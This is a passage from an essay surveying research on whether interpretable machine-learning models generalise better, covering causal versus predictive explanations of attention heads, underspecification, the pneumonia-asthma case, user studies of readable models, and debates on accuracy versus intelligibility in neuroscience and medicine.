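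A feature can predict an outcome while working against it. A long queue outside a swimming pool is a reliable sign of a busy day, but it also puts some people off, so shortening it would bring in more swimmers. In the brackets models, the predictive test showed what a head's presence reveals about the model, and the causal test showed what the head does. A researcher who used only the causal test would have missed a useful warning sign, and one who used only the predictive test might have disabled the wrong heads.

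The causal test was also a poor guide when Li and colleagues ran it on familiar strings. Equalising the weights lowered accuracy on these strings by only 0.6% on average, which made the heads seem unimportant, but the same change often had large effects on unfamiliar strings. Across models, the correlation between the two effects was only 0.24. One possible reason is that the models have backup mechanisms that work only on the kind of data they were trained on.

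Li and colleagues claim only that prediction and causation can split in this way, not that they generally do. The split was also less clear when they classified heads by their behaviour on familiar strings, as they had for the predictions. With that classification, equalising the weights tended to reduce nesting for both types of head, partly because a quarter of the second type behaved like the first type on unfamiliar strings. In a second experiment, 79 models learned to turn English statements into questions. One kind of head again predicted which rule a model would follow on new sentences, but interfering with these heads made almost no difference.

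The study depended on many small models whose possible rules the researchers knew. A company with a single large model has no such population to learn from and may not know which rules to look for. The experiments nevertheless show that an explanation can succeed at prediction even when it would fail a causal test.

### What researchers should require of an explanation

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that the rules of causal inference determine which conclusions an experiment can support. They apply the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal question to a language model that refuses harmful requests. From lowest to highest, researchers may ask whether an internal pattern is correlated with refusal, whether changing the pattern makes refusal more common, or whether the change would have made the model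 refuse a particular request that it answered. Evidence at one level does not settle a question at a higher level.

Suppose that adding a pattern to a model's internal values makes the model refuse more often. This shows that the pattern can control refusal in the conditions tested, but not that the model normally uses it to decide, that no other pattern would work, or that the effect will survive a new way of tricking the model. In a pilot study of 186 claims from 50 papers, Joshi and colleagues found that roughly half could be read as going beyond the evidence. That figure depends on how they interpreted verbs such as "encodes", which some authors may use loosely.

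Questions about what would have happened in a particular case are easier to investigate in networks than in people. The pool manager can't find out whether a family that stayed away would have come at a lower price, but a researcher can rerun a model on the same request with one internal value changed. Joshi and colleagues still consider these questions difficult, because the answer depends on what the researcher holds fixed and may not apply to other requests.

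They also want researchers to state which explanations their evidence cannot tell apart. For example, networks A and B look identical until somebody swaps an internal value, and the linear swaps still can't settle the order in which network D adds its numbers. Researchers who know this in advance can see what further test to run and where an explanation might fail.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define mechanistic interpretability as the search for explanations of the network itself, rather than of the larger software system around it. Under their definition, these explanations must refer to things that really exist in the network, describe the chain of causes from input to output without gaps, and be falsifiable, so that some possible observation would count against them. The result of Sutter and colleagues shows that a causal explanation can easily fail the falsifiability requirement. If the map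 can be arbitrarily complex, then under the theorem's conditions no result of a swap could count against the proposed algorithm.

The definition of explanatory faithfulness has a similar problem. It requires the intermediate steps of an explanation to closely match the network's internal values. But a step such as "x + y" gives a single number and a layer may contain thousands, so someone has to translate one into the other before comparing them. Unless the definition also limits that translation, nearly any explanation of a capable network will count as faithful.

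Li and colleagues are more permissive. They note that other sciences often rely on correlations, as when geneticists link red hair to a different response to painkillers, and that editing a single gene can disturb unrelated processes. They ask why mechanisms should be easier to isolate in a neural network. For them, it is enough that nesting is part of a scientific model that correctly predicts what the network will do, even if the heads that reveal nesting do not carry it out.

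Others judge explanations by their practical use. According to Joshi and colleagues, Neel Nanda and colleagues argued in 2025 that researchers should choose test tasks on which success would bring them closer to an ultimate goal, and measure progress by the results. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on a test task is informative only if it depends on something that also holds outside the task. Probes based on sparse autoencoders, for example, have worked on one set of data and failed on another. A pragmatist could accept this and add the other data to the test, but that helps only with changes somebody has anticipated. For other changes, the only guide is some knowledge of why the explanation works.

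Méloux and colleagues also call themselves pragmatists, but they require nearly everything the causal camp does. They treat an explanation as a simplified stand-in for the network, useful to the extent that it supports prediction and manipulation and continues to do so under interventions. This is close to what Watts and colleagues ask of explanations in social science. The practical disagreement is therefore mostly about explanations that pass one test and fail the other, where the right choice depends on the purpose. Someone deciding whether to trust a model with unfamiliar inputs can use a reliable warning sign whatever its causal role, but someone who wants to repair the model needs to know which parts produce the fault.

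An explanation can pass all of these tests without being one that people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi recognise this and propose a separate conjecture, the principle of explanatory optimism, which holds that humans can understand the algorithms by which networks generalise. They argue that mechanistic interpretability cannot succeed if it is false. The conjecture may be true of some networks and not others, or only of rough descriptions. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that the precision an explanation needs depends on its use, so a rough account might be enough to steer a model but too imprecise to guarantee its safety.

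## Interpretability as evidence of how a model will generalize

Interpretability could be a useful sign that a model will succeed, even though interpretable models can fail and opaque ones can succeed. People who insist on interpretable models often do so because they can't test a model in every situation where they will use it, and they trust it more if they can see how it works.

### Watts's objection to interpretability as a proxy

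In his slides, Watts gives two reasons why people care about interpretability. The first is that they find it rewarding to understand things, which is a preference and so can't be wrong. The second is that they use interpretability as a proxy for generalisation and causation, which Watts calls "wrong in principle and often wrong in practice". He argues that researchers who want a model that generalises or captures causes should test for that directly. He also thinks it is misleading to recommend an interpretable model as more likely to be right if one simply finds it more satisfying.

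Watts makes a parallel argument about automated decisions, where people treat explanations as a proxy for accountability. A bank could explain every loan it refuses without anyone holding it accountable for its mistakes, so he wants people to establish accountability directly. He still finds interpretation useful in the process, for example in choosing between models.

"Wrong in principle" is too strong if it means that interpretability cannot be evidence of success. Logical independence only rules out treating interpretability as a guarantee. Clouds can occur without rain, for example, but they are still evidence that rain is coming. However, interpretability is of little use as a proxy for success when people can test for success directly. Watts's advice is therefore as good as the direct tests that people can carry out.

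### What direct tests leave undecided

Researchers can test a model only under conditions they can sample, and models that score the same under those conditions may behave differently elsewhere. Suppose that a swimming pool has 300 visitors on ordinary days and 500 on school holidays. In the records, an ice-cream van parked outside on every holiday and on no other day. A model predicts attendance as

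300 + aH + bV,

where H is 1 on holidays and 0 otherwise, and V is 1 when the van is there and 0 otherwise. H and V are equal on every recorded day, so the model fits perfectly whenever a and b add up to 200. It also fits any days that the manager held back for testing.

The usual way to train such a model is to start with random values of a and b and repeatedly adjust them to reduce the error. Since H and V always match in the records, each step changes a and b by the same amount, so the difference between them never changes. A copy of the model that starts with a at 30 and b at −50 ends with them at 140 and 60, while a second copy that starts at −20 and 40 ends at 70 and 130. No test on the records could distinguish the two copies, but if the van breaks down during a holiday and 500 people come anyway, the first predicts 440 visitors and the second predicts 370.

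Alexander D'Amour and colleagues named this problem in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (2020). A training procedure is underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution but behave differently under other conditions. In one experiment, D'Amour and colleagues trained copies of a network to detect signs of diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, changing only the random numbers used during training. The copies were about equally accurate on photographs from types of camera in the training data, but their accuracy varied more on photographs from a type that was absent from it.

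Both versions of the pool model are fully readable, so readability does not prevent underspecification. But anyone who reads that the model adds 60 or 130 visitors when the van is there can ask whether ice-cream vans really attract swimmers, which nobody would think to ask from the test score alone. D'Amour and colleagues mainly recommended more tests, designed for the conditions in which people will use the model, which is close to Watts's advice. However, someone has to think of testing the model on a holiday without the van, and the records may not contain one.

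### Asthma and the risk of dying from pneumonia

The best-known example of people finding such a problem by reading a model is a 1990s project to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could treat the others at home. Rich Caruana and colleagues describe it in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The project's researchers tried several kinds of model, and a neural network was the most accurate. Another method produced readable rules, one of which was that asthma lowers a patient's risk of dying.

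The rule described the data correctly. Pneumonia patients with asthma did die less often, because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care. A hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have withheld the treatment that had lowered these patients' death rate. The researchers suspected that the neural network had learned the same pattern, and perhaps other dangerous ones that nobody had noticed, so they decided not to use it on patients.

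Caruana and colleagues later trained a generalised additive model, with a separate curve for each input and extra terms for some pairs of inputs. It was about as accurate as the best opaque methods they tried. It also treated asthma as lowering the risk, but doctors could see the term responsible and remove it.

Watts's advice to test directly would have been hard to follow here. The asthma rule would have passed any test on held-out records from the same hospitals, because those patients had received the same care. A causal test would have meant sending some asthma patients home at random to see whether more of them died. Reading the rules was a substitute for that experiment, which would have been unethical.

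Yet the case doesn't show that interpretability is a good proxy. The readable models contained the mistake too, so anyone who trusted them because they were readable would have put patients in danger. The doctors recognized the mistake because they could read the rule and already knew about asthma. Without that knowledge, they might have taken the rule for a discovery.

### Whether readable models help people notice mistakes

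The pneumonia researchers were experts looking for problems. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) examined whether readable models also help ordinary users. In four experiments, a total of 3,800 participants predicted the prices of New York apartments with the help of a linear model.

Some participants had a model with two inputs, the number of bathrooms and the floor area, and others had a model with eight. Some saw the model's coefficients, such as $350,000 per bathroom, and others saw only its predictions. All saw the same apartments and, with one exception, the same predictions, so any difference in their behaviour had to come from how the researchers presented the model.

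The first experiment had 1,250 participants, including a group with no model. After practising on ten apartments, participants with a model went through twelve more. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction, and then estimated the price themselves. Those who saw the two-input model with its coefficients were best at guessing the model's predictions, so that version was the most interpretable in that sense. But they followed it no more closely than other participants followed the eight-input model with hidden coefficients. Following it more closely would have improved their estimates on ordinary apartments, where the model was more accurate on average than the people using it.

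The last two apartments were unusual. The model didn't account for the relation between bathrooms and bedrooms, so it greatly overvalued an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms. Participants who could see the coefficients corrected this mistake less than those who couldn't. Their estimates were also less accurate for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms. Yet they could have noticed the problem, because the screen showed that three bathrooms alone added $1,050,000 to the price.

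Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues then looked for the reason:

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high, close to typical American prices | The results were nearly the same as in the first experiment |
| 3 | 1,000 | Participants estimated every price before they saw the model, then revised their estimates | Those who saw coefficients corrected mistakes better than in the earlier experiments |
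| 4 | 800 | Some participants saw a note pointing out unusual apartments | Seeing coefficients made people worse at correcting mistakes, but the difference almost disappeared with the note |

The third experiment also measured how far people moved towards the model's prediction. For example, somebody who first guesses $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has moved halfway. Participants moved about equally far whether they had the readable two-input model or the opaque eight-input one.

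These results suggest that the coefficients distracted people from the apartments. In the first two experiments, the people who saw all eight coefficients did worst at guessing the model's predictions, following it and estimating ordinary prices. The experiments are good evidence that showing users how a model works does not automatically protect them from its mistakes. They are much weaker evidence about experts who examine a model before anyone uses it, because nobody had asked the participants to look for faults. Like the pneumonia case, they also come from an earlier period of AI, and a current language model has billions of numbers to read rather than the nine in a linear model with eight inputs.

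### Probing a model that nobody can read

With models of that size, people may have to learn how the model behaves without being able to read it. Mangalam and Kiyono (2026), in *Stop comparing spells*, an essay on mathematical methods in medicine, separate three properties that people often confuse:

- interpretability, which is whether people can read a method's mathematics and follow the reasoning from inputs to outputs
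- mechanistic validity, which is whether the method captures real biological mechanisms or only statistical patterns
- interrogability, which is whether people can probe its behaviour systematically, even if they can't read it

One of their examples shows how little interpretability can reveal about mechanistic validity. Doctors use a heart recording to measure the QT interval, the time the heart's main chambers take to activate and recover electrically. The interval gets shorter as the heart beats faster, so doctors correct it for heart rate. Bazett's formula divides it by the square root of the time between beats in seconds, while Fridericia's formula divides it by the cube root. If a man has a heart rate of 100 and an interval of 360 milliseconds, Bazett's formula gives 465 and Fridericia's gives 427. A common limit for men is 450, so his interval is too long by Bazett's formula but normal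 by Fridericia's. Any medical student can understand both formulas, but that isn't enough to tell which is right. Researchers had to test them on patients' heart recordings to learn that Bazett's corrects too much at high heart rates.

People can still probe an opaque model. Mangalam and Kiyono imagine a network that gives a patient a 73% chance of developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, within six hours. Nobody can read the reason from the network, but doctors can change the blood test results in the input and see whether the prediction changes. They can also check which variables matter most and what the wrongly flagged patients have in common.

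The pneumonia researchers could have probed their neural network in this way, by entering the same patient with and without asthma and comparing the risks. But they would have had to think of asthma or try everything. If a model uses 50 yes-or-no facts about a patient, checking each fact for one patient takes 50 comparisons, checking every pair takes 1,225, and checking every group of three takes 19,600. If the model is a short list of rules, someone can find the strange ones by reading it, without guessing where to look. This advantage over probing shrinks as the model grows.

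Interrogation extends Watts's direct tests from recorded cases to invented ones. The pool manager can get her model's prediction for a holiday without the van even if no such day has occurred. She then has no actual attendance to compare it with, so she has to judge the prediction by what she knows about swimmers and vans. Reading the model depends on background knowledge in the same way.

Mangalam and Kiyono call the three properties independent, but they also write that mechanistic validity and interrogability "presuppose a foundation of interpretability". Taken literally, these statements conflict, but Mangalam and Kiyono probably mean that an unreadable model can still capture a mechanism, though people will find it harder to tell whether it does. This seems right in general, although the heart formulas show that being able to read a model may not be enough to tell. It is also doubtful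 that interrogability is independent of interpretability, because people who can read a model and calculate its outputs can also probe it, even if nobody has.

### Whether looking inside gives more warning than testing

The bracket experiments of Li and colleagues are among the few recent studies to measure whether a network's internals predict how it will behave in new conditions. Certain attention heads partly predicted which rule a network would follow on unfamiliar strings, which tests on familiar strings did not. But running the networks on a few unfamiliar strings would have been the quickest way to find out. Examining a network's internals is therefore most useful when people don't know which new conditions to test, or can't create them.

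Researchers can score an inspection method by how well it predicts which networks will fail. Suppose 100 networks pass the same tests, but 30 of them rely on a shortcut that will fail in use. An inspection flags 24 of these 30 and wrongly flags 7 of the other 70. Of the 69 networks it does not flag, only 6 will fail, so choosing one of them reduces the risk from 30% to about 9%. If the inspection had flagged the same share of good and bad networks, it would not have reduced the risk, however convincing its reports were. Watts's demand for direct testing applies here to the inspection method rather than to each network. To run such a test, researchers need many networks whose failures they already know about, like those Li and colleagues had, and the results may not carry over to much larger networks.

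### Does accuracy come at the cost of understanding?

Many researchers believe that the most accurate models must be opaque. If interpretability and predictive success are logically independent, this can't be true for every subject, but it can be true for some, such as the lamp controlled by coin tosses.

In *Prediction versus understanding in computationally enhanced neuroscience*, Chirimuuta (2020) argues that the trade-off does hold for models of what neurons compute. One of her cases is software that turns activity in the motor cortex, which helps control movement, into movements of a cursor or robotic arm. A method from 1986 assumes that each neuron has a preferred direction and fires most when the person intends to move that way. The software adds up the preferred directions, weighting each by how strongly its neuron fires. If one neuron prefers "down" and fires four times as strongly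 as another that prefers "left", the cursor moves about 14 degrees left of straight down. Researchers can tell roughly where the cursor will go without calculating anything.

The method wrongly assumes that the neurons' preferred directions are evenly spread, but researchers used it successfully for nearly three decades. A neural network trained on recordings now moves the cursor to its target faster and is less affected by day-to-day changes in the neurons' responses, but its builders can't describe how it relates firing to movement.

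Her other case concerns vision. Early models described a neuron as adding up the light in some parts of its field of view and subtracting the light in others. They predicted responses to simple dots and bars fairly well, but not to photographs or films. Unlike them, one neural network trained only on responses to flickering noise, like the picture on an untuned television, predicted responses to films of real scenes fairly well. The older models were easier to read, so in this case readability was a misleading sign of out-of-distribution success.

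Chirimuuta traces the network's accuracy and its opacity to the same cause. The neurons probably compute a complicated non-linear function, and the network predicts well because it approximates that function closely. She argues that a close approximation can't also be linear, easy to draw as a circuit or built on a few explicit assumptions about the neurons. Even if researchers could write out the network's equations, the equations would have too many terms for anyone to see how changing one would affect the result. She expects this trade-off between accuracy and intelligibility to remain even with better methods of analysing networks. She also expects it wherever researchers have to predict a complicated system outside the laboratory, though she doesn't claim that it holds throughout science.

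On her view, simple models can provide understanding even though they are false, because people can understand a complex system only by simplifying and distorting it. If so, a model's ability to provide understanding is hardly evidence that it will generalise. The history of astronomy supports the same conclusion. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding?* compares AI in neuroscience to the thousand years in which astronomers predicted the planets' movements with epicycles, small circles whose centres move along larger ones. The essay treats epicycles as an example of prediction without understanding. But astronomers could draw every circle and follow every step, so the epicycles were highly interpretable by most definitions.

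Crook and Kästner, in *Don't Fear the Bogeyman*, deny that there is a trade-off between a model's accuracy and how well it helps neuroscientists understand the brain. They accept that an accurate model may be harder to understand than a simple one, but argue that neuroscientists use models only as a means to understand the brain. In their example, some behaviour depends on five factors. Bob predicts it by adding two of them, and understands his model perfectly. Alice has an accurate model with all five, but she always forgets one and sometimes mixes up the others' weights. Suppose the true value is 0.8a + 0.9b + 0.7c + 0.2d + 0.1e, and the factors are 10, 2, 10, 5 and 5, so the correct answer is 18.3. Bob predicts 12. Alice predicts 17.8 if she leaves out the last factor, or 18.6 if she also swaps the first two weights. Crook and Kästner conclude that, other things being equal, Alice understands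 the behaviour better than Bob does, though she understands her model less well than he understands his.

The example assumes much of what Chirimuuta disputes, because it measures understanding by the accuracy of predictions. Someone who read the answers off Alice's computer would be even more accurate, but few people would say that this person understood the behaviour best. Crook and Kästner's standard for understanding is broader, and includes answering questions about the behaviour and knowing how to change it. Alice may well do better on those too, since she knows about factors that Bob has left out. But her model has only five terms, so the example does not show that people could get the same benefit from a network with millions.

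Their evidence from neuroscience is more persuasive. In a 2022 study, Kozachkov and colleagues trained networks to remember items during a delay. Some had connections that changed briefly with use, as connections in the brain do. Both kinds of network could ignore distractions, but those with changing connections were less impaired by losing some of their connections, and their activity was more like that of the prefrontal cortex. The researchers learned something about memory by varying one feature of the design and comparing the results, without reading every parameter.

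Chirimuuta could accept this result, because her argument concerns what a single accurate model of a neuron's responses can tell people. That narrow claim is plausible for the cases she describes, but it doesn't follow that neuroscientists who use such models will understand less about the brain. Crook and Kästner themselves regard it as an empirical question whether those neuroscientists will understand more.

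In medicine, Mangalam and Kiyono suspect that apparent trade-offs often arise because nobody has tried hard enough to build a good readable model. They cite Caruana's pneumonia model, which lost no accuracy by being readable. They also consider a harder, hypothetical case, in which a readable model detects 75% of imminent cardiac arrests and an opaque one detects 85%. In 1,000 arrests, the opaque model would detect 100 more. They would accept the opaque model only if serious attempts at a readable one had failed, the gain was substantial and people had probed the model thoroughly. But the example leaves out false alarms. A hospital could raise the readable model's detection rate by lowering its alarm threshold and accepting more false alarms, so the two detection rates alone don't show that the opaque model is better.

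### Simplicity as a sign of success

People who want interpretable models often look for simple ones, assuming that simple models are easier to understand and more likely to be right. *Is Ockham's razor losing its edge?* (Dubova, Chandramouli and colleagues, 2025) reviews the evidence for both beliefs and distinguishes two kinds of simplicity, or parsimony. A model can be simple because it has few meaningful parts, such as causes or variables, or because it is inflexible and fits only a narrow range of possible data. Quantum electrodynamics, the theory of light and charged particles, has many parts but makes extremely precise predictions, so it is complex in the first sense and simple in the second.

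Inflexibility improves a model's predictions if the assumptions behind it are correct. For example, assuming that an untested drug has no effect is sensible if most untested drugs have none. Assuming that aspirin has no side effects would make predictions worse, because researchers know that aspirin affects the body in many ways. A model's simplicity is therefore a good sign only to someone who has reason to think its simplifications are right.

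Statisticians used to expect that a model with too many parameters would fit the noise in its data and predict badly. The review gives a counterexample using points scattered around a cubic curve. A straight line is too simple to fit them, and a polynomial of degree 20 swings wildly between them. But a polynomial of degree 1,000 predicts about as well as a cubic, because the fitting procedure tends to find a smooth curve among the many that pass through the points. Dubova and colleagues note that nobody yet knows how well such oversized models generalise to entirely new settings, where people most want a reliable sign of how a model will perform.

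Simplicity is also an unreliable guide to interpretability. A non-linear formula with a single parameter can produce almost any shape, including the outline of an elephant, but nobody can say what the parameter means. Scientists can make sense of a working memory model with thousands of simulated neurons by thinking of it in terms of brain areas.

Even a simple model that people understand perfectly can mislead them about the world. In one analysis that the review cites, the price of a LEGO set rises with the minimum age on the box, falls with it, or is unrelated to it, depending on whether the model also includes variables such as the number and weight of the pieces. Each version is easy to read, but a reader who sees only one may draw a confident conclusion about age and price that another would contradict.

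The review also describes how researchers can use opaque models to find readable ones. In one study, psychologists trained a complex model on about 40 million moral decisions from an online experiment called the Moral Machine, then used it to improve simpler models based on psychological theory. According to Dubova and colleagues, simple models derived from complex ones can be just as accurate, while simple models trained directly on the data often miss useful patterns. But if the complex model has learned that asthma protects people from pneumonia, a simple model that copies it accurately will contain the same mistake, although the mistake will be easier to find.
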